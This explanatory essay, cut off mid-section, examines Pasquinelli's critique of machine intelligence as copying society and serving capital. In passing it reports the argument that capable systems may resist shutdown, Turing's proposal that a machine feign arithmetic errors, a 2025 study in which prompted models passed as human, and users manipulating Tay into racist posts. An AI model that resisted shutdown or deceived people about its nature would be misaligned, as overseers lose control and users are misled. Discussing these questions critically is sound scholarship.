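# Matteo Pasquinelli's "Abnormal Encephalization in the Age of Machine Learning"

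## What the essay is and the 2015 anthology behind it

In *Abnormal Encephalization in the Age of Machine Learning* (2016), the Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli argues that the intelligence of computers copies society, meaning the habits and relations of many people as found in their data, and resembles neither a person nor a brain. Under capitalism, this copying gathers collective intelligence into privately owned data centres. He calls this process "encephalization", a biological term for the growth of a brain relative to its body.

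The essay is short and philosophical and contains no original experiments. It discusses the computing pioneer Alan Turing, the philosopher of technology Gilbert Simondon and the economist Friedrich Hayek before turning to capital. The art and theory journal e-flux published it in issue 75 in September 2016, and Czech, German and Spanish translations appeared by the end of 2017. Pasquinelli, born in 1974, had taught at the Pratt Institute in New York. He later moved to Karlsruhe and is now an associate professor of philosophy of science at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, according to the *Biography* on his website. He is best known for *The Eye of the Master* (2023), a social history of AI that won the Deutscher Memorial Prize.

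### Machine learning, capital and the general intellect

Pasquinelli writes for readers who already know roughly how machine learning works and have read some Marx. Both need a short account here.

Machine learning gets a computer to do a task without anyone writing out the rules. The programmer chooses a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers (parameters), and a measure of how wrong its answers are. A procedure then adjusts the parameters until the answers fit a set of recorded examples as closely as possible. For example, a delivery firm might predict trip times with the formula minutes = w × kilometres. Its records hold two trips, one of 2 km that took 13 minutes and one of 5 km that took 29. With w = 4, the formula gives 8 and 20 minutes, which are 5 and 9 minutes too low. Squaring these errors and adding them, a common way to measure error, gives 106. Raising w reduces the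 total until w reaches about 5.9, where the total is below 2; beyond that, it rises again. The firm keeps 5.9 and tests the formula on trips it left out of the fitting, because a formula can match old records and still fail on new ones. Neural networks, the models behind most current AI, have billions of parameters or more, but the principle is the same. For a language model, the examples are passages of text, and the basic task is to predict what comes next.

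The figure of 5.9 came from what couriers did on the road, including short cuts and red lights, not from a decision by anyone at the firm. Pasquinelli's argument relies heavily on the point that when a model's examples are records of human conduct, the pattern in the model is a pattern in that conduct. The point is weaker for models of weather or proteins, and weaker still for a program that learns a game by playing against itself.

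For Karl Marx, capital is money that circulates to make more money. An owner spends a sum on materials, machines and wages, sells the product for a larger sum, and reinvests much of it. Marx wrote this circuit as M–C–M′, meaning money, commodities, more money. In his theory the increase comes from labour, because workers add more value in a day than they receive in wages. Many economists reject that theory of value, but Pasquinelli's claim about data centres could probably be made without it, since the claim mainly relies on an account of who owns the machinery and what the machinery contains.

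That account comes from the idea of the "general intellect", a phrase from the notebooks Marx filled in 1857 and 1858, now called the *Grundrisse*. In a passage on machines, he observed that production was coming to depend less on each worker's hours and more on the science and know-how of society at large. Railways, telegraphs and self-acting spinning mules embodied this knowledge. These machines belonged to particular owners, even though people in general had produced the knowledge. Later Italian Marxists, including Paolo Virno, located the general intellect instead in living people's ability to talk, learn and cooperate. Pasquinelli inherits both versions, which are slightly in tension because the collective mind is already inside the machine in the first but remains at least partly free of it in the second.

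### Goldstein and the uses of breakdown

Many of the essay's concerns appeared a year earlier in *Alleys of Your Mind: Augmented Intelligence and Its Traumas* (2015), a collection of eleven chapters by philosophers, historians and media theorists. Pasquinelli edited the book and wrote its introduction and an appendix entry on the keyword "augmented intelligence". The main title comes from a 1981 song by the Detroit group Cybotron, which he calls the first techno track.

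The introduction opens with a complaint about how people tell the history of computing. Engineers tell it as the progress of rational control, which critics such as Max Horkheimer and Herbert Marcuse, of the Frankfurt School of social theory, deplored. Pasquinelli thinks both sides overlooked error. He goes back to cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines that took shape in the 1940s. Several of its first practitioners came from psychology and psychiatry. Unlike a later tradition, which treated the brain as an organ for representing an environment, they treated it as an organ for adapting to one, and an adaptive system is most interesting when something has disturbed its balance.

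His main authority for this is the neurologist Kurt Goldstein (1878–1965). According to *One hundred years of neuropsychology*, Goldstein worked in Frankfurt from 1914 to 1930 and headed a clinic there for soldiers with brain wounds from the First World War. He treated symptoms as the whole organism's response to its situation, and he held that other areas of the brain could compensate for a damaged one. In *Kurt Goldstein (1878–1965)*, Pow and Stahnisch (2013) see recent neuroscience as vindicating the latter view. After the Nazis arrested him and drove him out of Germany, he dictated his major book, *The Organism* (1934), in five weeks in Amsterdam.

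According to the University at Buffalo's *Kurt Goldstein*, Goldstein used the term "catastrophic reaction" for a breakdown in patients who cannot cope with what a situation demands. Pasquinelli extends the idea to healthy brains. On his reading, the brain normally produces "slight catastrophic reactions" of its own and, by working through them, arrives at new norms, or stable ways of behaving. He thinks abstract thought comes out of the same struggle. For example, a visitor from London who steps off a kerb in Paris looks the wrong way, gets a fright, and from then on looks towards the oncoming lane, wherever it is. A more general rule has replaced the habit that failed. Pasquinelli finds "an embryonic trauma" at the centre of every new abstraction, and he proposes that technologies which extend the mind develop in the same way.

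The clinical evidence shows that an organism can rebuild order after a breakdown, but it doesn't establish the much broader claim that abstraction in general comes from breakdown. In *The Organism*, Goldstein was impressed by how well patients readjusted, but they often did so by withdrawing to a narrower range of activity that they could still manage. Brain injury also frequently damaged their ability to form abstract concepts. Support for the broader claim has to come from the slight, everyday reactions rather than from the wounded soldiers.

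The step to machines is looser still, and Pasquinelli reports the best objection to it himself. The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem argued in a 1947 lecture that a machine cannot be ill because its parts have fixed purposes, whereas an organism can reorganise itself and so can go wrong in the proper sense. Pasquinelli answers with the historian David Bates, who found that the early cyberneticians were keenly interested in breakdowns and that Norbert Wiener, the founder of the field, saw precise technical counterparts to some psychological instabilities. This is good evidence of what the cyberneticians believed, but it leaves Canguilhem's point mostly unanswered. In ordinary machine learning, such as the delivery formula, the system improves through its errors, but the firm has fixed in advance what counts as an error. Goldstein's organism, on Pasquinelli's reading, can come out of a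 crisis with a different standard for what counts as one.

### Three fallacies about the singularity

Pasquinelli uses this to criticize talk of the singularity, the hypothetical moment when machines start to improve themselves and surpass human intelligence. He names three fallacies in such talk and takes most of the argument for each from someone else.

The *anthropocentric fallacy* is to expect human-like behaviour from machines. Pasquinelli relies here on the design theorist Benjamin Bratton, who wrote a chapter for the anthology. Bratton argues that engineers do not usually build complex technology by imitating living things, and that aeroplanes do not fly as birds do. If a machine's logic is not that of an animal, there is no reason to credit it with an animal's instinct to hunt and destroy. Bratton suspects that people most fear being ignored by AI. The argument about instincts works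 well against fears of machines that behave like film villains, but it is less effective against the worry that a system pursuing almost any goal may resist being switched off because it could not then reach that goal, since such resistance requires no instincts.

Pasquinelli uses the term *bootstrapping fallacy* for the idea that machine abilities rise along a smooth exponential curve. He cites the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith, who expected artificial minds to arrive in stages, such as autonomous navigation and then better-than-human perception, and who doubted that there would be "anything analogous to a mathematical singularity". A quantity has a singularity in this sense if it goes to infinity at a definite date, as it does when it grows in proportion to its own square (dx/dt = kx²). Exponential growth (dx/dt = kx) gets very large but stays finite at every date, so someone could accept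 Eliasmith's doubt entirely and still expect exponential growth, or growth in stages that come very fast.

The *singularity fallacy* proper is the belief that separate technologies will merge into one superior intelligence. Pasquinelli quotes the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling, who said in 2015 that the field had only "bits and pieces of the grand idea", since Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could talk but not grip, and the machines that could grip did not talk. This was a fair description of 2015, but it is a poor argument now, because single models handle text, images and speech, and researchers use such models to control robot arms. The point still holds only for how the field is organised, since several firms with rival systems do not form one mind, however general each system is.

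### Engelbart and augmented intelligence

The anthology proposes "augmented intelligence" as an alternative to the singularity. In the introduction, Pasquinelli argues that human intelligence is always artificial, since it creates new dimensions of cognition, and that artificial intelligence, as a human product, extends human intelligence. In the keyword entry, he traces augmented intelligence to *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report that the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, wrote at the Stanford Research Institute with US Air Force funding.

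Engelbart defined augmentation as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it and to find solutions. The gain might be speed, quality, or the ability to solve a problem that had looked insoluble. He had diplomats, lawyers and scientists in mind as well as engineers. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person, artifacts, language and working methods, in which a computer was one more artifact. In his opening example, an architect makes all the decisions while working with a computer "clerk". He enters a building's dimensions, views it on the screen from the road, and learns from the computer that one window will throw glare at drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

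Engelbart's research strategy was "bootstrapping." He proposed to begin with computer programmers, partly because the researchers were programmers themselves. A group of four to six people would build tools for their own work, use them to build better ones, and repeat the process, while a sister group turned the results into systems for everyone else. In AI, the word has since also come to refer to a system that learns to improve itself; Pasquinelli noted in 2015 that nobody had yet built one. Pasquinelli can praise Engelbart's loop while mocking the one in the bootstrapping fallacy because Engelbart's includes people in what improves.

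He then arranges the field along two axes. The technological axis runs from simple memory aids to complex knowledge machines. He divides it into four periods derived from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan: signs such as the alphabet and numbers, then information (radio, television, networks), then algorithms (data mining, simulation), and finally artificial intelligence, which he marks as a hypothetical limit. The political axis runs from the individual to society, with the general intellect at its far end. A diary would sit low on both axes. Cybersyn, the Chilean government's 1971 project to manage the national economy by computer, sits high on the political one. The architect Adrian Lahoud, in his chapter of the anthology, treats Pinochet's 1973 coup as Cybersyn's blind spot, a force that the network had no sensor to detect.

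Pasquinelli admires Engelbart's politics, which he calls progressive, but thinks them too easy. He objects that Engelbart assumed whatever augments individuals will at once augment humanity, and took no account of risks, "social frictions" or "cognitive traumas". Engelbart's report supports much of this criticism. Engelbart called the likely consequences "assumedly beneficial to a problem-laden world". He did think that getting people to accept the new techniques might become "the most critical problem of all", but his concern there was slow adoption, not the people the techniques might leave worse off. The most telling passage is in a fictional demonstration, where a computer reviews the record of a team's work and picks out the steps that contributed most and least. Engelbart's narrator is pleased that this gives the team an objective way of scoring one another and reports a "surprisingly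 positive psychological effect", but does not include the lowest scorer's view.

Pasquinelli's own scheme does not fix the fault, as he more or less admits when he writes that political conflicts "go unresolved" in it. Its two axes can show how far a technology reaches into society, but not who controls it.

### From augmented to machine intelligence

In the 2016 essay, Pasquinelli drops the term "augmented intelligence" and defines a new pair of terms in his first note. "Artificial intelligence" now means models of intelligence that resemble a human or another living thing, while "machine intelligence" means intelligence that does not resemble living things, including their feelings and consciousness. He hopes this more "secular" definition will help reveal unexpected correlations in social data instead of reinforcing norms of class, gender and race.

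The anthology's introduction treats artificial intelligence as a form of augmentation, but in the keyword entry Pasquinelli insists on separating the two, because "artificial intelligence" implies that the machine is fully autonomous. By 2016 he bases the distinction on whether machines resemble humans. This lets him deny both that the systems in data centres resemble us and that they are independent of us. His argument about capital requires only the second denial.

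The change also shifts the focus away from the user. Augmentation implies a beneficiary, who in Engelbart's examples is the person at the screen, but machine intelligence does not. A model fitted to the behaviour of a million people may give more power to the company that runs it and do little for those people. The new term lets Pasquinelli describe this without first explaining why it is not augmentation. Social friction, which he found missing in Engelbart, becomes the main subject.

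His approach has two drawbacks. It leaves out the architect and the clerk, although people were still using computers to think better in 2016. The note also classes the systems now running in data centres as "machine" rather than "artificial" intelligence by definition, when a sceptic would want an argument for that. A definition can distinguish the two ideas, but deciding which one fits a given system takes evidence about how that system works.

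## The 2016 argument against the person and the brain as models

### Fear of machines as animism

The essay starts with people who think that computers may become conscious. Pasquinelli calls artificial intelligence "animism for the rich", animism being the belief that things such as rivers, stones or storms have minds. He thinks people make the unknown less frightening by imagining that it has a mind, as they used to do with the night and engineers now do with data centres.

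He explains the habit through theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and intentions to others. For example, a girl who sees her father move the biscuits while her brother is out knows her brother will look in the old cupboard. She has to keep track of a belief she knows is false, which most children can do by about age five. He also calls this "metacognition", though psychologists usually use that word for thinking about one's own thinking. Adults use the same ability when they play poker or listen to a politician. It can also be excessive, as in conspiracy theories or the case of Eija-Riitta Eklöf, who married the Berlin Wall.

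Pasquinelli counts the fear of a supercomputer waking up among these excesses. He writes that an abnormal theory of mind usually serves "as a substitute for confronting more fundamental political issues". His examples are California's "ruling-class engineers" and Elon Musk. In a note, he traces Musk's worries about AI to the business practices of Google, Musk's competitor.

### Two lineages

He then divides the history of machine intelligence into two lineages, citing the historian Andrew Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010). The analytical lineage runs from Leibniz through Charles Babbage to Turing. It treats the brain as an organ that represents the world in language, and thinking as manipulating those representations by logical rules. A burglar alarm, for example, follows the rule "ring if the system is on AND (the door is open OR the window is broken)." Engineers can build any such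 rule from circuits for AND, OR and NOT, called logic gates, so a machine can think if thought consists of such rules.

The holistic lineage consists of the early cyberneticians, such as Norbert Wiener and the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, and their idea of the adapting brain, which the 2015 anthology had already taken up. In the late 1940s Ashby built the homeostat, a set of four linked electrical units that contained no representation of the outside world. When a disturbance pushed it too far out of balance, it changed its own wiring at random until it became stable again.

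Pasquinelli concedes that the two lineages are not a perfect contrast. Machine learning shows how much they overlap, since a neural network adapts to its examples but runs on chips made of logic gates. The lineages are therefore easier to defend as two ideas of what a brain does than as two kinds of machine. Turing belongs to both, which is a problem for the essay because it treats him mainly as a representative of the analytical lineage's view of the mind.

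### The imitation game and social convention

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator's questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, while she tries to help the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He offered this as a substitute for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

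Pasquinelli objects that the Turing test makes intelligence a matter of "good manners" and familiarity with social conventions. The test rewards a machine for answering as a normal person would and overlooks any intelligence of a different kind. He calls it "a grand machine for the recognition of the Same". He also repeats a suggestion that Turing, as a closeted gay man, had lived under the same demand to appear normal.

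Part of this argument fails against Turing, whose test does not require artificial intelligence to resemble a human. Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves the name of thinking but "is very different from what a man does". He called the objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could still play the imitation game well. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, he treated success in the game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so a machine that fails may still think.

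Even so, Turing's 1950 paper contains better evidence for the charge than the essay uses. One critic had argued that a machine could not think unless it had feelings. Turing replied that nobody can inspect other people's feelings either, and that we get by on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He assumed that the machine's best strategy was to answer as a man would. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the witness pauses for about thirty seconds, then gives an answer that is 100 too low. Turing wrote that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

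In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot puts convention, or at least human reaction, at the centre of Turing's test. She argues that if Turing had only wanted to measure what a machine can do, he could have set it some tasks, and had no reason to hide it, give it a human rival and make it deceive. She thinks he was studying the interrogator. In 1948 he had written that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. On her reading, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game played in the actual world.

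This would make the test an exercise in theory of mind, as Pasquinelli says it is. It would also weaken his complaint that the test reinforces, without questioning, the habit of seeing minds in machines, because Turing would have identified that habit and openly based his criterion on it. Someone could still reject the criterion, but would need a different argument.

Pasquinelli compares the Turing test with the story of the master and the slave in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Two people each need the other to recognise them as conscious beings, and they fight for that recognition. One gives in to save his life and becomes the other's slave. The master's recognition is now worth little to him, because it comes from someone he regards as hardly more than a thing. The slave, who has feared death and has to work, gradually comes to see his own mind in the things he makes. In both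 Hegel and Turing, a mind counts as a mind when another mind recognises it. But Pasquinelli writes that in the Turing test "politics evacuates the field", whereas Hegel makes the power relation explicit.

The comparison holds for recognition, though Hegel's two parties both have something at stake and are both changed by the struggle. In Turing's game, the interrogator risks nothing and the machine's view of the interrogator does not count. This arguably helps Pasquinelli, since the rules fix who judges whom and give nobody a way to challenge it. Turing was more aware of the politics than his game suggests. In 1950 he remarked that intellectuals were especially likely to believe in human superiority, because they valued thinking more highly than others did. In a radio talk the following year, he said he expected them to oppose intelligent machines for fear of losing their jobs.

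### Turing's learning machines

Pasquinelli finds an earlier idea of Turing's more compelling than the Turing test, and he regrets that philosophers of mind have paid so much more attention to the test. In *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing described "unorganised machines", networks of simple units connected largely at random. A teacher would train the network, for example with rewards and punishments, until it did something useful. Turing compared such a machine to the cortex of an infant.

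Pasquinelli is probably right about the philosophers, but Turing did not abandon learning machines for the imitation game. His 1948 report already contains a version of the game, played with chess, and his 1950 paper ends with a long section on learning machines. There he estimated that a program for the game would need at most about a thousand million binary digits. He could write a thousand a day, so sixty people would need fifty years, provided that they threw nothing away. He wanted a "more expeditious method" of getting a machine through the test, and proposed programming something like a child's mind, which he imagined as a notebook with "lots of blank sheets", and then educating it. He expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

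The essay also makes too much of its epigraph, "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." Turing said this to the London Mathematical Society in his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he was answering an argument based on Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The argument was that human mathematicians can see that these statements are true, so no machine can equal them. Turing replied that mathematicians make mistakes when they try new techniques, and that the theorem does not count against a machine that is equally free to make them.

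Pasquinelli reads Turing's 1947 lecture as equating intelligence with fallibility. He then moves to a machine that copies human mistakes, and from there to "cosmic plagiarism", in which machines repeat routines that already bore humanity. But the mistakes in the lecture come from using methods that aren't guaranteed to give the right answer, and they need not look human. Turing did recommend imitating human mistakes in 1950, when he suggested that a machine give wrong answers to sums, but only to disguise it in the imitation game.

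### A Turing test in 2025

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, provide evidence about what helps an AI system pass the test in practice. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person and gave a reason. They analyzed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

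Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1, played under two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some context, such as recent news. The other set added the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, does not know much about the world, leaves out apostrophes and full stops, and mostly replies in fewer than five words. For comparison, the researchers included the older model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

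| System | Overall | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73 | 69 | 76 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56 | 45 | 65 |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic instructions | 38 | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 36 | 28 | 42 |
| ELIZA | 23 | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 21 | 17 | 25 |

Guessing at random would give 50 per cent. With the persona, GPT-4.5 did better than that in both groups, so interrogators chose it more often than they chose the real person. By the figure in Turing's prediction, the models did not even need the persona. With only the basic instructions, interrogators picked out the human in 64 per cent of games against GPT-4.5 and 62 per cent against LLaMa, which is under his 70. (The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that scholars disagree over whether he meant that figure as a pass mark.)

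These results give considerable support to the charge of social convention. The persona did not improve GPT-4.5's reasoning, and it instructed the model to seem less knowledgeable, yet the success rate doubled. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The reasons interrogators gave most often for their verdicts concerned linguistic style (27 per cent) and conversational flow (23 per cent). Interrogators who picked a witness because it did *not* know something were among the most accurate. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures "humanlikeness" and is not a direct test of intelligence, which is close to what Pasquinelli wrote nine years earlier. They also suggest that the undergraduates may have been harder to fool because they could check for things that students on one campus share, such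 as slang and places to have lunch.

The persona helped the model pass as a member of a particular age group, with that group's conventions. "Good manners" is the wrong phrase for those conventions, since the teenager can barely manage five words. Convention also can't be the whole explanation. Some interrogators thought ELIZA was too rude to be an AI, but it still lost about three games in four, and a model that could not follow the conversation would presumably do little better with the persona. The interrogators also chose their own questions, and the rules allowed them to ask for a sonnet, a sum or a chess problem, as in Turing's examples. Longer games with expert interrogators might reward something else.

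### Simondon's alternative

Pasquinelli rejects copying the brain or the living organism as a way to make a mind, just as he rejects imitating a person's habits. He draws on Gilbert Simondon, who thought that philosophers usually begin too late, with finished individuals, and then ask what they consist of. Simondon wanted to explain individuation, the process that produces individuals.

Simondon's best-known example is a crystal. Water that holds more dissolved salt than is stable may stay liquid for a long time. It is metastable, meaning it looks settled but has the potential to change. When a tiny seed crystal falls in, a solid layer forms around it, and each layer acts as the template for the next. Neither the seed nor the liquid already contained the finished crystal. He calls this kind of spreading structure "transduction".

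A mind forms in a similar way but never finishes forming. In Pasquinelli's account of Simondon, it emerges to "solve the problems posed to the living being" by the world around it, and it draws on biology, technology and, above all, society. Pasquinelli illustrates the social part with the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whom Paolo Virno had already compared to Simondon. Vygotsky argued that a child's inner speech comes from speech with other people. For example, a father tells his daughter to start a jigsaw with the corners. The next day she says "corners first" aloud to herself, and a year later she only thinks it. Simondon called the part of a person that remains open to further shaping with others "transindividual".

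This gives Pasquinelli a reason to distrust both the organism and the information processor as models, since each describes one finished form and neglects the process that produces it. But the argument does not obviously exclude machines, because a language model also gets its abilities from other people's words, perhaps more completely than the girl does. Pasquinelli says that the transindividual remainder separates people from technological artifacts, but he doesn't argue for this claim. Simondon's phrase about problems suggests a better answer. The girl wants to finish the jigsaw and minds if she can't, whereas the sentences a model learns to predict are not answers to any problem of its own. That answer is less secure for AI agents that pursue a goal over many hours, but it at least identifies what the two sides would have to argue about.

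### Open-ended intelligence

Other readers of Simondon were more hopeful about machines. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, asked what it means to *become* intelligent instead of what it means to be intelligent. Pasquinelli introduces the biological term in his title, "encephalization", when discussing their work, and uses it for the formation of a mind.

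In *Open-Ended Intelligence* (2016), which Pasquinelli quotes at length, Weinbaum and Veitas define open-ended intelligence as a process in which many different agents interact and reach progressively higher levels of coordination. The agents settle their differences locally, each helping to determine the other, and so form groups that behave as new individuals. For example, when a swarm of bees looks for a home, scouts come back from different sites and dance to advertise them. Good sites attract more dancers, until thousands of bees fly off together to a place that no single bee chose for them. Weinbaum and Veitas see the same process in evolution, brains, slime moulds and human organisations. They call it truly general intelligence because no goal fixed in advance limits it.

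Pasquinelli replies that this merges the biological and the technological, the two forms Simondon was trying to get past, and so makes the living organism the model for the machine again. He calls this the biomorphic fallacy, and repeats the anthology's point that aeroplanes do not fly the way birds do. He also quotes their observation that "many believe" the internet will one day awaken, and treats it as a declaration of animist belief.

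The criticism is only partly fair. Reporting that many people believe something does not mean endorsing it. The definition describes a pattern that bees and companies might share, and it does not require a machine to look or work like an animal. The aeroplane example even supports Weinbaum and Veitas, because birds and aeroplanes fly differently but the same aerodynamics explains both. Pasquinelli can hardly object to biological vocabulary as such, since he uses "encephalization" in his own title.

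He could have drawn a stronger objection from his politics. When warehouse workers and their employer settle a strike, each side helps determine what the other does and a new arrangement results, as the definition requires. But the employer owns the warehouse, and a definition that covers both the strike and the swarm leaves out which side had to give way.

### Whether the diagnosis answers the fear

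Even if the engineers fear AI because of an overactive theory of mind, they could still be right. A man may worry about a lump because his mother died of cancer, and the lump may still be malignant. Pasquinelli himself says that suspicion is useful in a hostile environment, where a thing that does not move may be "alive and dangerous", and it could not be useful there if it were always wrong.

Those who believe machines can think can also explain their opponents' views by motive. Turing thought that many people rejected thinking machines because they wanted humans to stay superior, and he suggested that they needed "consolation" more than refutation. He may have been right about their motives, and Pasquinelli may be right about the engineers', but neither explanation is evidence about machines.

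The main arguments for AI risk do not depend on a machine becoming conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that most goals would give a very capable system reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), is more concerned with badly specified objectives. A system with the sole objective of cutting hospital waiting times might turn away complicated patients, and it would need no feelings about them to do so. Bostrom and Russell both attribute goals to machines, which Pasquinelli could call theory of mind. But people also say that a chess program is trying to win, and this helps them predict its moves without supposing that it is conscious. Harm does not depend on consciousness either, since a program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not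 it feels anything.

Pasquinelli's best reply is that he is criticising an ideology, not estimating a risk. One stated target of *The Nooscope Manifested*, a later text by Pasquinelli and Vladan Joler, is the idea of AI as "a political form that would be autonomous from society and the human". Someone can accept Bostrom's argument and still notice that talk about the machine's possible goals draws attention away from the people who own it and decide what it is for. A company that warns about uncontrollable AI may also be presenting itself as the only party competent to control it.

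This is a serious point, but the essay lacks the evidence to support it. Pasquinelli would have to show that fear of runaway machines has displaced arguments about ownership and work, and his guess about Musk and Google falls far short of showing that. The fear could just as well have the opposite effect, since people who think a company may lose control of its machines have a strong reason to ask who allowed it to build them.

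## The 2016 argument that machine intelligence copies society and serves capital

### Whether everything computes

In the second half of the essay, Pasquinelli argues that machine intelligence copies society and serves capital. He begins with pancomputationalism, the idea that everything in nature computes. The physicist Stephen Wolfram holds a version of it in which natural laws are best understood as programs. In a 2009 documentary, the inventor Ray Kurzweil looks at a stormy ocean and sees computation in it.

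Pasquinelli replies that computation extracts valuable information and discards the rest. He calls it "a process of capitalization" because selecting for value is an economic activity. Atoms do not select anything, so in his view anyone who says they compute mistakes an economic process for a natural one.

This doesn't follow. Reversing a list of names is a computation that discards nothing. A girl who adds up the scores after a card game keeps the useful number and forgets the rest, but she isn't circulating money to make more money, which is what Marx meant by capital.

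The main accounts of physical computation described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* do not refer to economic value. On the most permissive account, a thing computes if its states match the steps of a program. For example, a rock warming in the morning sun passes through four temperatures. If we label these 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock has carried out a very simple program. Other accounts require each state to cause the next, which rules out the rock because the sun causes the temperature changes. The mechanistic account requires parts whose organised function is to process something according to rules. A calculator meets this requirement, but a rock or an ocean does not, so Pasquinelli could have denied, without mentioning capital, that the ocean computes.

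Wolfram's claim also differs from the one Pasquinelli attacks. Wolfram hypothesizes that a few simple rules, applied repeatedly, generate everything in the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little positive evidence for views of this kind. But the hypothesis is not about useful information, so it equates nature with capital only if one already accepts Pasquinelli's definition. Pasquinelli is still right that somebody paid for the computers people build and decided what they should keep, and the rest of his argument needs little more than that.

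### Hayek's prices and Uber's

Pasquinelli's next example of intelligence outside any individual mind is the market. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. A shipper knows which steamer will sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house is about to come up for sale. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without sharing it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users use less of it. Some switch to substitutes, which become more expensive too. Hardly anyone needs to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. Hayek compared the price system to "a system of telecommunications". He thought no central authority could replace it, because official statistics group things together and so hide differences in place and quality that may matter.

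Pasquinelli reads this as a theory of a general intellect that exists only in prices, not in machinery. He thinks Uber and Airbnb have proved it wrong, because they "centralize price calculation" in global databases in real time. In his view, this combines the worst of central planning with the worst of deregulation.

Hayek, however, defined central planning as the direction of a whole economy under one plan, and these companies do not do that. Uber prices its own rides, but the cost of petrol, cars and rent is set in markets it does not run. Airbnb is an even weaker example, since its hosts can set their own prices. Hayek's "halfway house" of monopoly, in which an organised industry does its own planning, would better describe a platform that dominated its trade. Platforms also rely on what he called the "man on the spot". A driver who knows that a concert ends at ten may wait outside the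 hall, and the database records her decision only afterwards.

Even so, Hayek did not foresee that phones would report where cars and passengers are from minute to minute, which gives Uber a central record of some of the local, fleeting knowledge he thought statistics would miss. Nobody sees the whole of his tin market, but Uber sees all the requests and cars on its platform, while a driver sees only an offer. This gives the company power over the other people in the market, even though it plans nothing beyond its own service. Pasquinelli's argument would be stronger if it rested on that power.

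He also suggests that Hayek might have been the first to use a modern, functional notion of information, three years before Claude Shannon's mathematical theory. But the engineer Ralph Hartley had already proposed a measure of information in *Transmission of Information* (1928), based on physical rather than psychological considerations. The measure is *n* log *s* for a message of *n* symbols, each chosen from *s* possibilities. Shannon cited Hartley's work as part of the basis for his own theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*.

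### Sociomorphic intelligence

Pasquinelli calls machine intelligence "sociomorphic", or shaped like social relations. He means that it copies patterns across many people rather than the features of one person. For example, a supermarket might use a model to find that customers who suddenly stop buying wine often buy nappies eight months later. Few customers could have noticed this pattern from their own shopping. He thinks computers can "imitate, amplify, and accumulate social relations", and compares them to a magnifying mirror. People feed their racist, sexist and classist biases to algorithms, which then "warp them further".

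His first example is the New York Police Department, which he says acknowledged at a March 2016 conference that its crime-predicting algorithms had a class and racial bias. NYU Law's *Tyranny of the Algorithm?* lists the department's director of analytics among the speakers, and he may have said this. In accounts of the opening panel, however, the criticism came from Jennifer Lynch, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group. According to HuffPost's *Great Challenges Raised in Entrusting Data with Ethical Questions*, she said that the New York police and others had accumulated racially charged data. NYU Law's *Predictive policing and human rights on the table* also reports her warning of a "feedback loop", in which old records lead police back to the same places, where they find the same crimes. On the same panel, Jeff Brantingham of PredPol, which sells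 prediction software, said that its program uses the place, time and type of crime but not information about the people involved. That doesn't answer Lynch's objection, because data about places is enough to create the loop she described.

The other example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after it posted racist messages. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016), users reportedly produced some of these messages by asking Tay to repeat what they had typed, though Tay generated others itself. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some of Tay's users. Repeating a sentence doesn't make it worse, and people attacking a chatbot are a poor sample of society. Tay better supports Pasquinelli's more modest remark that companies can easily misdesign such systems.

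### When a copy becomes an amplifier

Whether a system amplifies a bias or preserves it depends on what people do with its output. Suppose two districts, Northside and Southside, have the same amount of crime. The police have 100 patrols a day, and each patrol records one incident wherever it goes. On the first day, out of habit, they send 60 patrols north and 40 south, so they record 60 incidents in Northside and 40 in Southside. The table shows the results after a second day under three rules.

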